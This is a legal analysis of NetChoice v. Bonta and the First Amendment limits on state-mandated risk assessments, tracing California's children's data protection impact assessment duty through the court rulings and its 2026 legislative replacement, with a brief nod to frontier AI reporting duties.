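# NetChoice v. Bonta, mandated risk assessments and frontier AI safety duties under the First Amendment

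## When a duty to report counts as regulating speech

American governments have long ordered companies to study the dangers of their products and write down what they find. In 2022 California extended this practice to the internet with its Age-Appropriate Design Code Act (the Design Code), which required online businesses to write a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) for every service that children were likely to use, describing how the service might harm them. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Google, Meta and X, sued. In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2024), a three-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit federal appeals court held that the DPIA duty probably violated the First Amendment. California had defended the duty as a by-product of its rules on children's data, but the judges treated it as an order to speak. States have since placed comparable duties on frontier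 developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, which raises the same question of whether an order to assess a danger and write down the result is a safety rule or compelled speech.

Whether a reporting duty regulates speech determines how much the state has to prove under the First Amendment. If a law regulates only conduct, a court asks whether it is rationally related to a legitimate aim, and nearly every law is. If the law regulates speech, the government usually has to satisfy a harder test, called heightened scrutiny, which many laws fail. A state defending a reporting duty therefore begins with the conduct defense, which holds that the law regulates what a business does and that any effect on speech is incidental (a by-product of a rule aimed at conduct), so heightened scrutiny does not apply.

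### The conduct defense

The defense is strongest in *Arcara v. Cloud Books, Inc* (1986), a U.S. Supreme Court case about a bookshop in Erie County, New York. The shop lawfully sold sexually explicit books, but investigators also found prostitution on the premises, and the district attorney sought to close it for a year under a public health statute. The owner objected that the closure would stop it selling books. Chief Justice Warren Burger answered that the owner could sell the same books at another address, and that the same objection could be made to any legal penalty, since every penalty burdens somebody's speech a little. A person who pays damages has less money for political advertisements, and a thief in prison cannot make speeches in the park. Middle Tennessee State University's *Arcara v. Cloud Books, Inc*, an encyclopedia entry on the case, quotes Burger's central reason, which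 was that the statute targeted "unlawful conduct having nothing to do with books or other expressive activity."

Under Burger's opinion in *Arcara v. Cloud Books, Inc.*, a court still applies First Amendment scrutiny if the conduct that drew the penalty was itself expressive, or if a law nominally about something else inevitably singles out people engaged in expression. His example of the second exception was an earlier case about a state tax on paper and ink that fell on a handful of newspapers. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor agreed that the First Amendment did not apply in *Arcara*, since otherwise the police could not arrest a newscaster for a traffic violation without a constitutional inquiry. But she warned that a city would raise First Amendment concerns if it used a nuisance law as a pretext to close a shop because of its indecent books.

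Justice Harry Blackmun dissented, arguing that the First Amendment protects against all laws that abridge speech, not just those directed at expression. In his view, the majority had let states suppress speech without justification as long as they used general rules. Courts have since largely followed Burger. According to Campbell's *Speech-Facilitating Conduct* (2016), the justices often treated incidental burdens on speech as First Amendment problems before the mid-1980s, but since *Arcara* they have mostly stopped doing so for general rules about nonexpressive conduct.

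The exception for expressive conduct comes from *United States v. O'Brien* (1968). The government prosecuted David O'Brien for burning his draft card in protest against the Vietnam War. Because burning the card carried a message, the Court asked whether the law was within the government's power, whether it furthered an important or substantial interest, whether that interest was unrelated to suppressing expression, and whether the incidental restriction on speech was no greater than necessary. The Court ruled against O'Brien because the government needed the cards to run the draft, an interest unrelated to the message of his protest.

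A company writing a report has to speak, which neither the bookshop nor O'Brien had to do, so *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006) is a closer comparison. Congress had told universities to give military recruiters the same access to students as other employers or lose federal money. Law schools that objected to the military's policy on gay service members pointed out that equal access meant sending emails and posting notices for the recruiters. The Court agreed that this was compelled speech but called it "plainly incidental" to a regulation of conduct. A school had to send emails for the military only if it sent them for other employers, and the emails helped recruiters gain access to students, which Congress was regulating for its own sake.

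*Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011) lists the standard examples of laws that burden speech only incidentally and so need no First Amendment defense. A ban on race-based hiring may require an employer to take down a "White Applicants Only" sign, an ordinance against outdoor fires may stop someone from burning a flag, and antitrust law may forbid agreements in restraint of trade. But the majority held that the Vermont law before the Court, which restricted the sale and use of pharmacy records for drug marketing, burdened speech directly because it was aimed at particular speakers and content. The majority also said that creating and disseminating information is speech, which is a problem for any state defending a reporting duty.

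A reporting duty does not fit easily among these examples. The rule in *FAIR* would still have governed access to campus without the emails, but a reporting duty often requires nothing besides the report. This is roughly why the Ninth Circuit refused to treat the DPIA like the law schools' emails. A state relying on the conduct defense therefore needs to identify a separate act that it regulates and that the report serves.

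### What Chiles v. Salazar changed

In March 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Chiles v. Salazar* narrowed the defense that a law regulates professional conduct and affects speech only incidentally. Kaley Chiles, a licensed counselor in Colorado who uses only talk therapy, had challenged a state law that barred counselors from trying to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity. Two lower courts accepted the defense and applied only rational-basis review. Eight justices voted to reverse.

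Under Justice Neil Gorsuch's majority opinion, the test is whether a law regulates speech in the case at hand, even if it mostly regulates conduct. Colorado had argued that its law mostly regulated conduct because it covered a wide range of treatments, including electric shocks. A law against disturbing the peace usually applies to brawlers, but when California used one in the 1960s against Paul Cohen for wearing a jacket with an obscene slogan about the draft, the only "conduct" was the words. A federal ban on material support for terrorist groups usually applies to money and weapons, but it regulated speech when the government threatened to use it against people giving legal advice.

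The U.S. Supreme Court majority then restated when a burden on speech is incidental, saying the cases turn on "two entirely different questions". One is whether the law restricts speech only because the speech is integrally related to unlawful conduct, as with an offer to sell contraband. The other is whether the law restricts expressive conduct only for reasons unrelated to its content, as an ordinance on outdoor fires does. Colorado's law failed on both counts, because Chiles's clients were free to pursue the changes she talked to them about, and the state permitted some views on the subject while forbidding others.

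How much the decision changes the law on mandated reports is debatable. NetChoice, which benefits from a broad reading, says that the "labeling game" in online speech cases is over. That goes further than the holding, because Colorado was suppressing a viewpoint and the majority kept both of the exemptions that matter to disclosure law: factual, uncontroversial disclosures in commercial speech, and speech that a law restricts only incidentally while regulating conduct. Justice Elena Kagan, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, wrote separately that a law based on content but neutral between viewpoints would pose "a different and more difficult question." Most reporting duties are probably of that kind, because the state chooses the subject and lets the company reach its own conclusions, although the way the state frames the subject can favor a view.

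Still, a reporting duty would have difficulty satisfying the two questions. The state's reason for requiring the report is not that the company's speech is part of a crime, and a duty to write about a named risk is related to content. The questions also concern laws that restrict speech, so they are an odd fit for laws that compel it. A state's best support is what the majority wrote about informed consent. A doctor has to tell a patient the risks of an operation, and that duty usually escapes strict scrutiny because it accompanies a separate physical act, which would be an assault without the patient's consent. A state could argue that a risk report accompanies the release of a product in the same way. The majority opinion neither draws that analogy nor rules it out.

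A state could instead ask for a new exemption, but one would be hard to get. The majority required persuasive evidence of a long tradition of regulating that particular kind of speech. It would not let Colorado assemble such a tradition from licensing, informed consent and malpractice rules, and it noted that the first state law licensing counselors seems to date only from 1976. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, the only dissenter, thought that states had always had power over medical treatment and did not lose it merely because a treatment consisted of words.

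### Why compelled facts are speech

In *Wooley v. Maynard* (1977), the Supreme Court held that freedom of speech includes the right to refrain from speaking, even if someone forced to speak remains free to disagree afterwards. New Hampshire stamped its motto, "Live Free or Die", on car number plates. George Maynard, a Jehovah's Witness, covered it up because it offended his beliefs, and the state prosecuted him. The justices ruled that New Hampshire could not make Maynard display a message he rejected on his car.

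Unlike a motto, a risk report may contain only facts. The Court considered whether that difference matters in *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988), which concerned a North Carolina law requiring professional fundraisers to tell potential donors what share of past collections had reached charities. The Court struck down the requirement even though the figure was true and donors might well have wanted it. It reasoned that an order to state a fact also changes what the speaker says and may burden the message he wants to give.

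This protection also covers businesses. The Ninth Circuit said in the DPIA case that forced disclosure of even purely commercial information triggers First Amendment review, and that review may apply even when only officials will read the document. For the second point, the court relied on a 2021 decision against California's requirement that charities report the names of their major donors to the state. That precedent is somewhat distant because it concerned freedom of association. Reporting duties can still be valid, but the state has to justify them, and how hard that is depends on which test the court applies.

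### The three tests

Laws that regulate speech by its content face strict scrutiny by default, and a law that orders someone to write about a particular subject normally counts as one. Under strict scrutiny, the government must prove that the law is "narrowly tailored to serve compelling state interests," and it rarely succeeds.

Courts apply intermediate scrutiny to commercial speech under the test from *Central Hudson* (1980), in which the Supreme Court struck down New York's ban on promotional advertising by electric utilities. The First Amendment protects commercial speech only if it concerns lawful activity and is not misleading. To regulate protected commercial speech, the state must show that its interest is substantial, that the regulation "directly advances" that interest, and that it is "not more extensive than is necessary" to serve it. States sometimes win under this test, but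 a judge can ask for evidence that the law works and can ask whether a narrower law would be enough.

Zauderer review is the lenient test. Philip Zauderer, a lawyer in Ohio, advertised that clients who lost their cases would owe no legal fees. Ohio required him to add that they might still owe court costs, and in 1985 the Supreme Court upheld the requirement because an advertiser has little constitutional interest in withholding a plain fact about his own terms. As courts now apply the test, according to Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, a disclosure must be "purely factual and uncontroversial", "reasonably related" to a substantial government interest, and not "unjustified or unduly burdensome". Most disclosure laws reviewed under this test survive. But judges disagree on whether it applies to disclosures that don't correct a deception,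 which matters a good deal in litigation over AI training data.

Both of the easier tests apply only to commercial speech, so it matters whether a risk report falls into that category. The core of the category is speech that proposes a transaction, such as an advertisement. *Bolger v. Youngs Drug Products* (1983) dealt with a harder case, a condom maker's pamphlets that mixed advice about venereal disease with promotion of its products. The Court considered whether the pamphlets were in the form of advertisements, whether they referred to a specific product, and whether the company had an economic motive for mailing them. No factor was enough by itself, but together they strongly supported calling the speech commercial. The Court designed these factors for speech that a company volunteers. A company files a risk report because the law requires it, and the report is not in the form of an advertisement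 and sometimes goes against the company's economic interest. Some judges therefore use a broader definition, under which speech is commercial if it informs the parties to an actual or possible transaction.

The word "uncontroversial" had little effect until *National Institute of Family and Life Advocates v. Becerra* (2018), known as *NIFLA*. California required licensed pregnancy clinics, many of them run by opponents of abortion, to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortion. The Court refused to apply *Zauderer* because the notice was not about the clinics' own services and because abortion was "anything but an 'uncontroversial' topic." The majority said it was not questioning health and safety warnings long considered permissible.

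*NIFLA* left unclear what sort of controversy counts. In 2019 the Ninth Circuit upheld a city's rule that shops warn buyers about carrying mobile phones in their pockets, because the warning did not make retailers take sides in a heated political dispute. According to Sokhansanj and Arnold, later rulings in the same circuit went against cancer warnings for the food chemical acrylamide and the weedkiller glyphosate because scientists disagreed about the risk. If scientific disagreement is enough, a company can escape the lenient test by showing that experts dispute the danger. The dangers experts dispute are usually new, so laws that require companies to report on risks nobody has yet measured well are the most vulnerable to this argument.

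### Facial challenges and preliminary injunctions

Chiles asked only that Colorado not apply its law to her. Trade associations usually bring a facial challenge instead, arguing that a law is invalid across its applications. In most fields, a facial challenger has to show that the law could never be valid, or that it has no plainly legitimate sweep. The test is easier to meet in speech cases. The Court restated it in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a dispute over Florida and Texas laws on how social media platforms moderate posts. A law is invalid if its unconstitutional applications "substantially outweigh its constitutional ones." A court first works out everything the law covers, then decides which applications violate the First Amendment and weighs them against the rest. The justices sent both cases back because the lower courts had not done this analysis.

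The test is hard for a challenger to meet when a statute covers many different activities, and much easier when it puts the same duty on every company. A reporting duty can easily be of the second kind, as the DPIA duty was.

Most of the rulings on reporting duties so far concern preliminary injunctions, which stop the state from enforcing a law while the case goes on. The challenger has to show that it is likely to win, that it is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the injunction, that the balance of hardship favors it, and that an injunction serves the public interest. In speech cases, the parties mostly dispute whether the challenger is likely to win. A judge who grants the injunction is predicting the outcome from an early record, and later evidence can change that prediction. But a company deciding whether to write a report this year has to rely on it.

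### The questions in order

A court reviewing a reporting duty asks whether the duty regulates speech, whether that speech is commercial, which test applies, and whether the law passes it. For example, suppose a city inspects a restaurant's kitchen, requires the owner to keep meat cold, scores the visit, and makes him post the resulting letter grade in the window.

The inspection and the rule about meat regulate conduct. If the city closes the place because of rats, the owner can no longer advertise on the chalkboard outside, but under *Arcara* that doesn't give him a First Amendment claim. If he must also record the refrigerator's temperature twice a day, the law is making him produce information. But the entries exist to show whether he has followed a rule about refrigerators, so the argument that the requirement regulates conduct has real force, as it did for the emails in *FAIR*.

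The card is different because it is compelled speech. The owner has to display a message that he did not choose and that may drive customers away. The speech is very likely commercial, since it describes the service at the place where people decide whether to buy it. The city should win under *Zauderer*, because the grade reports the result of an actual inspection on a published scale, the purpose is to prevent food poisoning, and displaying a card in the window is a small burden. The nearest decided case supports the city, since a federal appeals court in 2009 upheld New York City's rule that chain restaurants post calorie counts. A judge who confined *Zauderer* to deceptive advertising would apply *Central Hudson* instead and might ask why the city could not publish the grades on its own website. The city would probably still win, but it would have to bring evidence.

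Now suppose the city drops the card and orders the owner to write a report on whether his menu could harm his customers' well-being and what he will do about it. He has to form his own opinion about salt, sugar and portion sizes, on which nutritionists disagree, rather than copy an inspector's finding. He then sends the report to an official he isn't trying to sell anything to. The report is harder to classify as commercial or factual speech than the card was, and a court could well apply strict scrutiny, even though the city's interest in diners' health is unchanged.

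## NetChoice v. Bonta: why California's conduct argument failed

The Design Code required an online business to form its own view of how its service might harm children, write it down, and plan what to do about those harms before children used the service.

### What the law required

The California Age-Appropriate Design Code Act (2022) applied to businesses whose online services children, defined as anyone under 18, were likely to use. It also covered general services if a significant number of children routinely used them, if they carried advertisements marketed to children, or if they had features known to interest children, such as games, cartoons or celebrities with young fans.

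Such a business had to complete a DPIA before offering any new service, product or feature to the public. For services already running, the deadline was July 1, 2024. The business had to review each DPIA every two years and keep it as long as children were likely to use the service.

The Act defined the DPIA as a "systematic survey" of risks arising from a company's "data management practices". Each DPIA had to state the service's purpose, how it used children's personal information, and what risks of "material detriment to children" those practices created. It also had to address eight factors, "to the extent applicable". Four covered content a child might encounter online, contacts who might target the child, conduct the child might witness or take part in, and contacts who might exploit the child. The Act used the phrase "harmful, or potentially harmful" in all four. Two more covered whether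 the service's algorithms and targeted advertising could harm children. The last two covered features that keep children on the service, such as autoplay, notifications and rewards for time spent, and the collection of sensitive personal information. The Act did not define "harm" or "material detriment", so a business had to decide what they meant to write the report.

If the assessment identified a risk, the business had to document it and "create a timed plan to mitigate or eliminate the risk" before children used the service. Read literally, this requires a plan but leaves unclear whether the business also had to address the risk before launch. But California called it "the mitigation requirement" in court, and the judges read it as a duty to act on the risk as well as to write about it.

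Companies had to submit their DPIAs only if the Attorney General asked in writing. They had three business days to provide a list of their DPIAs and five to provide the documents themselves. The Act kept the DPIAs confidential, exempted them from public records requests, and let companies keep attorney-client privilege over what they submitted.

Only the Attorney General could sue. The maximum penalty was $2,500 per affected child for a negligent violation and $7,500 for an intentional one, so a negligent violation affecting 100,000 children could have cost $250 million. Only a business in "substantial compliance" with the DPIA provisions had a right to written notice before being sued and 90 days to cure the violation without penalty.

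### The injunction of 2023

NetChoice sued in December 2022, well before the duty was due to start. In September 2023 Judge Beth Labson Freeman, a federal district judge in Northern California, blocked the entire Act. According to the Ninth Circuit's account, she reasoned that the DPIA duty regulated speech because it required businesses to give the government their "ideas and analysis about likely harm" and then deal with the risks, for instance by removing speech. She found it difficult to tell whether the Act regulated only commercial speech, so she assumed in California's favor that intermediate scrutiny applied. She held that the challenged provisions would probably fail even that test. She accepted that the state had a substantial interest in children's well-being, but not that the provisions fit that interest closely enough.

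Freeman also blocked parts of the Act that NetChoice had not challenged. Her main reason was that the notice-and-cure procedure depended on the DPIA, so without the DPIA the state could not enforce the rest as the legislature had planned.

California appealed. A Ninth Circuit panel of Judges Milan Smith, Mark Bennett and Anthony Johnstone heard the case in July 2024 and ruled a month later, in an opinion by Smith. The panel kept the injunction against the DPIA duty and the provisions that referred to it, and lifted the rest of it.

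### "Incidental" to what?

California mainly argued that the Act regulated conduct and that the DPIA was "incidental" to its goal of protecting children from excessive collection and use of their data. The judges replied that the "primary effect of the DPIA provision is to compel speech", unlike the law schools' emails in *FAIR*. Even if other parts of the Act regulated only conduct, they said, a state cannot protect a speech provision from challenge "by bundling it with other, separate provisions" that raise no First Amendment issue.

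California needed the judges to read the clause requiring a report together with the data rules it served, because the primary effect of such a clause, read alone, will nearly always be a report. Among those rules, the Act barred businesses from using a child's data in ways they knew, or had reason to know, were materially detrimental to the child. It also required them either to estimate users' ages with a certainty "appropriate to the risks" of their data practices or to give every user a child's protections.

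*Brief of the Electronic Privacy Information Center as Amicus Curiae* (2023), filed in support of California by a Washington research and advocacy group, explained how the DPIA fed into both. It pointed out that a company could be liable only for detriments it had identified or should have identified, and that the DPIA determined how accurate the age estimate had to be. A company that has never studied its data practices can't easily know which of them to stop. This connection is closer than the word "bundling" suggests, and the judges did not discuss it.

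Even so, the judges were probably right about *FAIR*. The law schools' emails followed from the access rule itself, but a business could have obeyed every data rule in the Design Code without writing a DPIA. California made much the same point in the same appeal when it tried to save the rest of the Act. It argued that a business could comply with the duty to warn a child who was being tracked even if it had never completed a DPIA, and the judges found that persuasive. But this argument made it harder to describe the DPIA as a by-product of the data rules, because it implied that they could work without one.

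The judges relied on *FAIR* and the list of examples in *Sorrell* for the law on incidental burdens. They cited *O'Brien* only when discussing another part of the Act, and they did not discuss *Arcara*. That omission makes sense, because the bookshop in *Arcara* was challenging a penalty for conduct other than speech, whereas California had ordered the speech directly. But it means the opinion gives little guidance on a law that punishes an unsafe act and uses the company's own report as evidence.

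### The cure period and confidentiality

California also described the DPIA as an incentive for businesses to manage children's data carefully, since those that completed one would have 90 days to cure violations. The state concluded that the duty did not compel anyone "to express a message".

This was the weakest of the state's arguments. The Act listed the DPIA among the actions a business "shall take", and its penalties applied to any business that violated the Act. A company that skipped the DPIA would therefore have broken the law as well as lost its cure period. California's argument would have fit a statute that let companies choose whether to write a report and gave some leniency to those that did. The judges addressed the point briefly, saying that the duty "clearly compels speech by requiring covered businesses to opine on potential harm to children."

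California's better argument was that the reports were confidential. The judges answered that the state had cited no authority showing that confidentiality takes compelled speech entirely outside the First Amendment, and they pointed to *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the case on charities' donor lists.

A ruling about freedom of association does not explain what is wrong with making a company say something in private. Other drivers could see the motto on George Maynard's car, but no customer would have seen a DPIA or connected the company with its contents. A better explanation, which the judges didn't give, is that the only outside reader of a DPIA would have been the Attorney General, who could sue the company for up to $7,500 per child. A company that had to say whether a video about dieting was harmful would have had good reason to guess what he thought and agree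 with him.

### Can a company assess exposure without judging content?

California next argued that the duty to mitigate risk "contains no reference to content whatsoever" and only required companies to address risks from their data practices. But several of the factors a company had to assess to find those risks concerned exposure to harmful or potentially harmful content, contacts and conduct. Because the mitigation plan had to respond to whatever the company found, the judges concluded that the plan referred to content through those factors.

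At oral argument, the state made a narrower argument, suggesting that a company could analyze the risk of children being exposed to harmful material without saying which material was harmful. The judges tested this with an example the state had used, in which a student looks up eating disorders for a school project and the service uses her data to show her more on the subject.

Suppose the extra material includes a hospital's list of symptoms, a memoir of recovery and a video praising long fasts. The company needs no opinions to count how many more items the student saw because of profiling. But in the DPIA it has to state whether the profiling creates a risk of material detriment, and the count alone doesn't show that. There may be no risk if the student received only the hospital's page, but there probably is one if she received the fasting video, and readers could reasonably disagree about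 the memoir. The judges' point was that the company has to sort the material before it can answer.

The judges also said that a company could not mitigate the risk unless it had "identified what content should be blocked." This is less convincing, because the company could stop using search history to choose recommendations for anyone under 18. The student's homework searches would no longer bring her a stream of videos, and nobody would have to classify any posts. A platform might object that choosing recommendations is itself an editorial decision, which *Moody* protects to some degree, but that is a different objection from the one the judges made.

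EPIC built its defense of the Act on this kind of remedy. It read the content factor as covering a company's use of personal data to steer children towards harmful material, but not merely hosting that material. It had evidence that steering is a real problem. According to a leaked Meta slide, teenagers who were dissatisfied with their lives were more likely to see negative content on Instagram. In a separate lawsuit against Meta, California and other states alleged that the company tested a change to its recommendation algorithm that made harmful loops less likely, then dropped it because of "a clear engagement cost".

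The text gives EPIC some support, since the general description of the DPIA refers to data management practices. But the factors concern whether the "design" of a service could harm children, including by exposing them to harmful content, and design is broader than data use. An app that showed every user the same list of videos would not be using personal data to choose them, yet the content factor seems to cover it. EPIC's reading would make the DPIA look much less like censorship, but it would not solve the eating-disorder problem, which is already about steering, and the company would still have to give an opinion on what harms children.

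EPIC also stressed that companies had "a lot of discretion" in these assessments, unlike under a law in which the government labels content as harmful. That discretion helps California because the state is not deciding what children should not see. But it also hurts California because the state is demanding companies' opinions on a contested subject, and the more discretion they have, the more of the report is opinion.

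### Compelled opinion and "censors for the State"

The Ninth Circuit applied the First Amendment for two reasons. First, the DPIA duty compelled speech by making businesses give their views on harm to children. Second, the duty "deputizes covered businesses into serving as censors for the State", because they had to decide what was harmful and then protect children from it.

Both reasons applied to the Design Code, but another law could easily involve only one. A law that only required platforms to write an annual essay on whether they are good for children would compel opinion without causing any posts to be removed. If a state instead ordered platforms to keep harmful posts away from children but required no paperwork, they would have to suppress other people's speech but not explain their own views. The objection to compelled opinion depends on how contestable the required judgment is,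 while the censorship objection depends on whether the law leads companies to restrict speech.

The judges relied on *Interstate Circuit v. City of Dallas* (1968) for the censorship reason. In that case, the Supreme Court struck down a city ordinance that made film exhibitors tell the government whether their films were suitable for young people. The comparison is fair because the Court found the ordinance's standards too vague, and the Design Code's "potentially harmful" was hardly clearer. It is not exact because a Dallas city board could reject the exhibitor's classification, while under the Design Code the company made the first judgment alone, and an official would have questioned it only later, if at all.

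The judges presented each reason as enough to trigger First Amendment review. They applied strict scrutiny because the duty "compels speech with a particular message about controversial issues" and because it made private companies censor speech based on its content, but they did not say whether either reason alone would have required it. A state that asks for opinions but never requires anyone to restrict speech can therefore argue that this case did not settle which test applies to its law.

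The phrase "a particular message" also fits the Design Code poorly. The judges took the point from *NIFLA*, where California had written the notice that clinics had to post. The Design Code set questions but did not script the answers. A company could have answered that its service posed no risk, though the Attorney General might have disagreed. The judges may have meant that the state had chosen a particular subject, which businesses could not discuss without taking sides. That would be a reasonable ground for strict scrutiny, but it covers far more laws than a rule against scripted messages does, and the judges did not explain which they meant.

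### Why the duty fell for every business at once

NetChoice had brought a facial challenge, and while the appeal was pending, the Supreme Court reminded lower courts in *Moody* how demanding those are. The judges admitted that nobody in the case had paid much attention to the requirements. They decided that this did not matter for the DPIA duty, because the duty raised "the same First Amendment issues" in every application to a covered business.

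The argument relied on the words "to the extent applicable" in California's law, which let a business leave out factors that did not apply to its service. But to find out whether they applied, the business had to ask whether children might see harmful or potentially harmful material. Even the maker of a chess app with no chat function and no advertising would have had to ask this, though it might have answered in one line.

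The rest of the Act shows that a challenge is stronger when a provision affects speech every time it applies, but that this is not always enough. Most of the other provisions, such as the ban on "dark patterns" (interfaces that manipulate users into choices), did not necessarily affect protected speech. Freeman had considered mainly social media companies, which were only some of the businesses the Act covered, so the judges lifted her injunction against those provisions and sent them back to her. One provision, which required businesses to state their privacy policies and terms in language suited to children's ages, did compel speech every time. The judges lifted the injunction there too, because much of that speech was likely to be factual and uncontroversial and the provision might pass scrutiny in most cases.

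A challenger therefore has to show that a reporting duty compels speech in every case and that it probably fails the constitutional test in most of them. For the DPIA, the judges moved quickly from the first point to the second. The chess company's one-line answer hardly seems like a forced opinion on a matter of public controversy. NetChoice would reply that strict scrutiny depends on whether the state had a less restrictive way to reach its goal, and that if it had one for a social network, it also had one for a chess app.

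The ruling also blocked the provisions that referred to the DPIA, including the 90-day cure period. NetChoice's members therefore did not have to prepare the report, but they also lost their protection against immediate penalties.

### Why the reports were not commercial speech

Freeman had been unsure whether the speech was commercial, but the appeal judges said there was "no question" that the stricter test applied. They reasoned that a DPIA did far more than propose a transaction, because businesses had to comment on harms that came partly from other people's speech and had nothing to do with a sale. It also met none of the *Bolger* factors. The reports were not advertisements, they went beyond the company's products to "highly controversial issues of public concern", and businesses had no clear economic motive for writing them. A company's opinions about its service did not become commercial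 speech just because the service earned money.

The Computer & Communications Industry Association, another trade group, had made this argument early on. It told the district court in a brief that DPIAs were neither commercial speech nor "purely factual and uncontroversial", so neither of the easier tests could apply (CCIA, 2023).

Almost any mandated report would fail the factors on advertising and economic motive, so such reports can be distinguished only by their subject. A report on how a company's own product behaves is closer to commercial speech than a report on which ideas are bad for teenagers. The judges placed the DPIA in the second group and added that any commercial parts were too intertwined with fully protected speech to treat separately.

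Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University who supported NetChoice, observed in *Ninth Circuit Strikes Down Key Part of the CA Age-Appropriate Design Code* (2024) that the judges assumed in this part of the ruling that businesses can engage in non-commercial speech, although the Supreme Court "keeps suggesting that all corporate speech is commercial speech." If he has read the Supreme Court correctly, a state has more room to argue for intermediate scrutiny than this opinion allows. But that would not necessarily have saved the DPIA, which Freeman thought would fail intermediate scrutiny too.

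### Strict scrutiny and the alternatives

California named two interests, and the judges assumed for the sake of argument that both were compelling. The state lost because the DPIA duty was probably not the least restrictive way to serve either.

The first interest was protecting children from unwanted material pushed at them, such as videos promoting self-harm. To show how much more the duty covered, the judges quoted the ACLU's *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2024). The ACLU had pointed out that material capable of distressing a child includes online mental health communities, news about war, climate change and school shootings, and a teenager's own posts about a death in the family or a breakup. A cautious company might have treated all of it as a risk.

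The judges then said that California could instead have given companies incentives to offer voluntary content filters or application blockers, taught children and parents to use such tools, or relied on existing criminal laws against related unlawful conduct.

These are weak substitutes. An alternative counts against a law only if it would serve the state's purpose about as well, and the judges cited no evidence that these would. A filter works only if the content has been sorted and someone at home has switched the filter on. Criminal law doesn't apply to a lawful video, even if an algorithm shows it to an unhappy 13-year-old forty times. None of the three would make a company examine its own recommendation system before launch. But California had the burden of proof, and courts have often preferred parental tools to rules about what companies may show.

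California's second interest, in having companies proactively assess how their data practices and product designs might endanger children, was closer to the DPIA's purpose. The judges conceded that the factors on sensitive data and on features that prolong use were directly related to that aim, but they thought the wording was too general to help a company identify which practices were harmful. They also found that five of the eight factors concerned potentially harmful content, which was "hardly evidence of narrow tailoring". They suggested that the state could have defined data practices and product designs without referring to harmful content or proxies for it.

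This alternative is better than filters because it would keep the assessment and drop the part that raised the First Amendment problem. But the judges expressly left open whether a DPIA limited to the two factors on data and design would be valid.

The judges accepted that confidentiality might make the duty less burdensome, since companies would not have to discuss controversial subjects in public. But they added that it might also make the duty less effective at informing people about how companies use children's data. The second point rather misses California's purpose, which was to change what companies thought about before they launched a product, something a private memo can do.

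### Who supported which side

Briefs supporting NetChoice came from civil liberties groups as well as industry. According to EPIC's *NetChoice v. Bonta (CAADC)*, a page that collects the case documents, 21 state attorneys general, the American Academy of Pediatrics and a member of the Federal Trade Commission supported California. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supported NetChoice, as did the ACLU, the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that normally favors stronger privacy laws.

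California's supporters mostly argued that risk assessments are an ordinary regulatory tool. In the district court, EPIC and its allies described the Act as a regulation of business conduct and said that such assessments are common in the United States and abroad. They feared that a ruling against the Act would threaten many other privacy laws. The Institute for Law, Innovation & Technology told the appeal judges that Freeman had misunderstood what DPIAs are and how widely companies already use them. It compared the duty to one in California's general privacy law. The judges replied that the two were "vastly different in kind", because the duty in the general law covers figures on privacy requests, which are plain facts. The *Brief of Amici Curiae Privacy and First Amendment Law Professors* (2023) also supported California, so specialists in the field were on both sides.

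The argument that DPIAs are common is weaker than it looks, because DPIAs do not all require the same thing. Their widespread use does show that companies can write them at reasonable cost, and that a broad ruling would cause a lot of disruption. But a company can assess whether hackers could steal a customer database without any view on what people should read, while assessing whether a forum might upset a teenager requires one.

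On NetChoice's side, Goldman thought that the Act "nominally purports" to protect children's privacy but in fact advances censorship. Clay Calvert, a First Amendment scholar writing for the American Enterprise Institute, argued that California had tried to avoid the hard problems of regulating online speech by handing them to businesses. He considered the name "Data Protection Impact Assessment" (DPIA) misleading because it suggested a document about keeping data safe.

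The ACLU (2024) took a narrower position that seems closest to what the judges decided. It welcomed the end of provisions that made private companies censor "harmful content", but said that privacy protections not based on content are often constitutional. On that view, California erred by putting questions about content into a privacy law.

The censorship argument is strongest where a company would meet its duty by removing or hiding posts, and the Act gave companies strong reasons to do so. A platform facing penalties per child would probably delete a borderline post before it redesigned its recommendation system, because deletion is cheaper. California could point out that the Act never ordered any deletion. But because the Act left "potentially harmful" undefined and attached very large penalties, California had little answer to the concern that companies would remove posts just to avoid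 the risk.

### What became of the duty

The DPIA duty never came into force because Freeman enjoined it before its start date, and no court has held a trial on it. When the Ninth Circuit ruled on other parts of the Act in March 2026, it noted that the duty "remains enjoined".

The legislature did not wait for a final ruling. In September 2026, a bill by Buffy Wicks, who had also written the Design Code, became law. It repeals the original Act and replaces it with similar rules that include no DPIA. The California Assembly's *AB 2246 (Wicks)* (2026), a staff analysis written for the floor vote, explains the change by listing the DPIA among the portions that the Ninth Circuit had "deemed unconstitutional". This overstates a preliminary ruling, but it shows how much practical effect such a ruling can have.

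The new text, reproduced in CalMatters's (2026) record of the bill, requires businesses to take "reasonable steps" to prevent certain harms to children, including foreseeable physical harm and severe psychological harm. The maximum penalties double to $5,000 and $15,000 per child. The legislature added that businesses have no duty to monitor, screen or remove third-party content. The new law does not require a risk assessment, though a company may still write one because it could help prove that its steps were reasonable.

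## Risk assessments the ruling left open

The 2024 ruling left California's legislature room to keep some form of the risk report. The Ninth Circuit said that a duty to measure "certain types of risks" and disclose them to the government "might not create a problem". It called a reporting rule under the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA), the state's general privacy law, "a far cry" from the DPIA. In a footnote, the court declined to decide whether a shorter DPIA would be valid if it covered only the collection of sensitive data and features that prolong use.

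### How much the limits are worth

The judges did not need any of these passages to reach their result. That makes the passages dicta, which a later court can find persuasive but does not have to follow.

In the footnote, the judges reserved the question and gave no hint of how they would decide it. They did give reasons in the CCPA comparison, which they used to answer a warning that their ruling would endanger risk assessments across the country. They distinguished "purely factual information" from a company's opinion about what harms children, and a later court could apply that distinction to another law.

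The remark about "certain types of risks" is harder to classify. In the next sentence, the judges fault the DPIA because it concerned the risk that children would see "disfavored speech online", but they don't explain why a report on some other risk would be acceptable. They can't have meant that such a report escapes the First Amendment, since in the same opinion they apply it even to purely commercial disclosures. They made the remark while deciding which test to apply, so they probably meant that a report on other risks might face an easier test than strict scrutiny.

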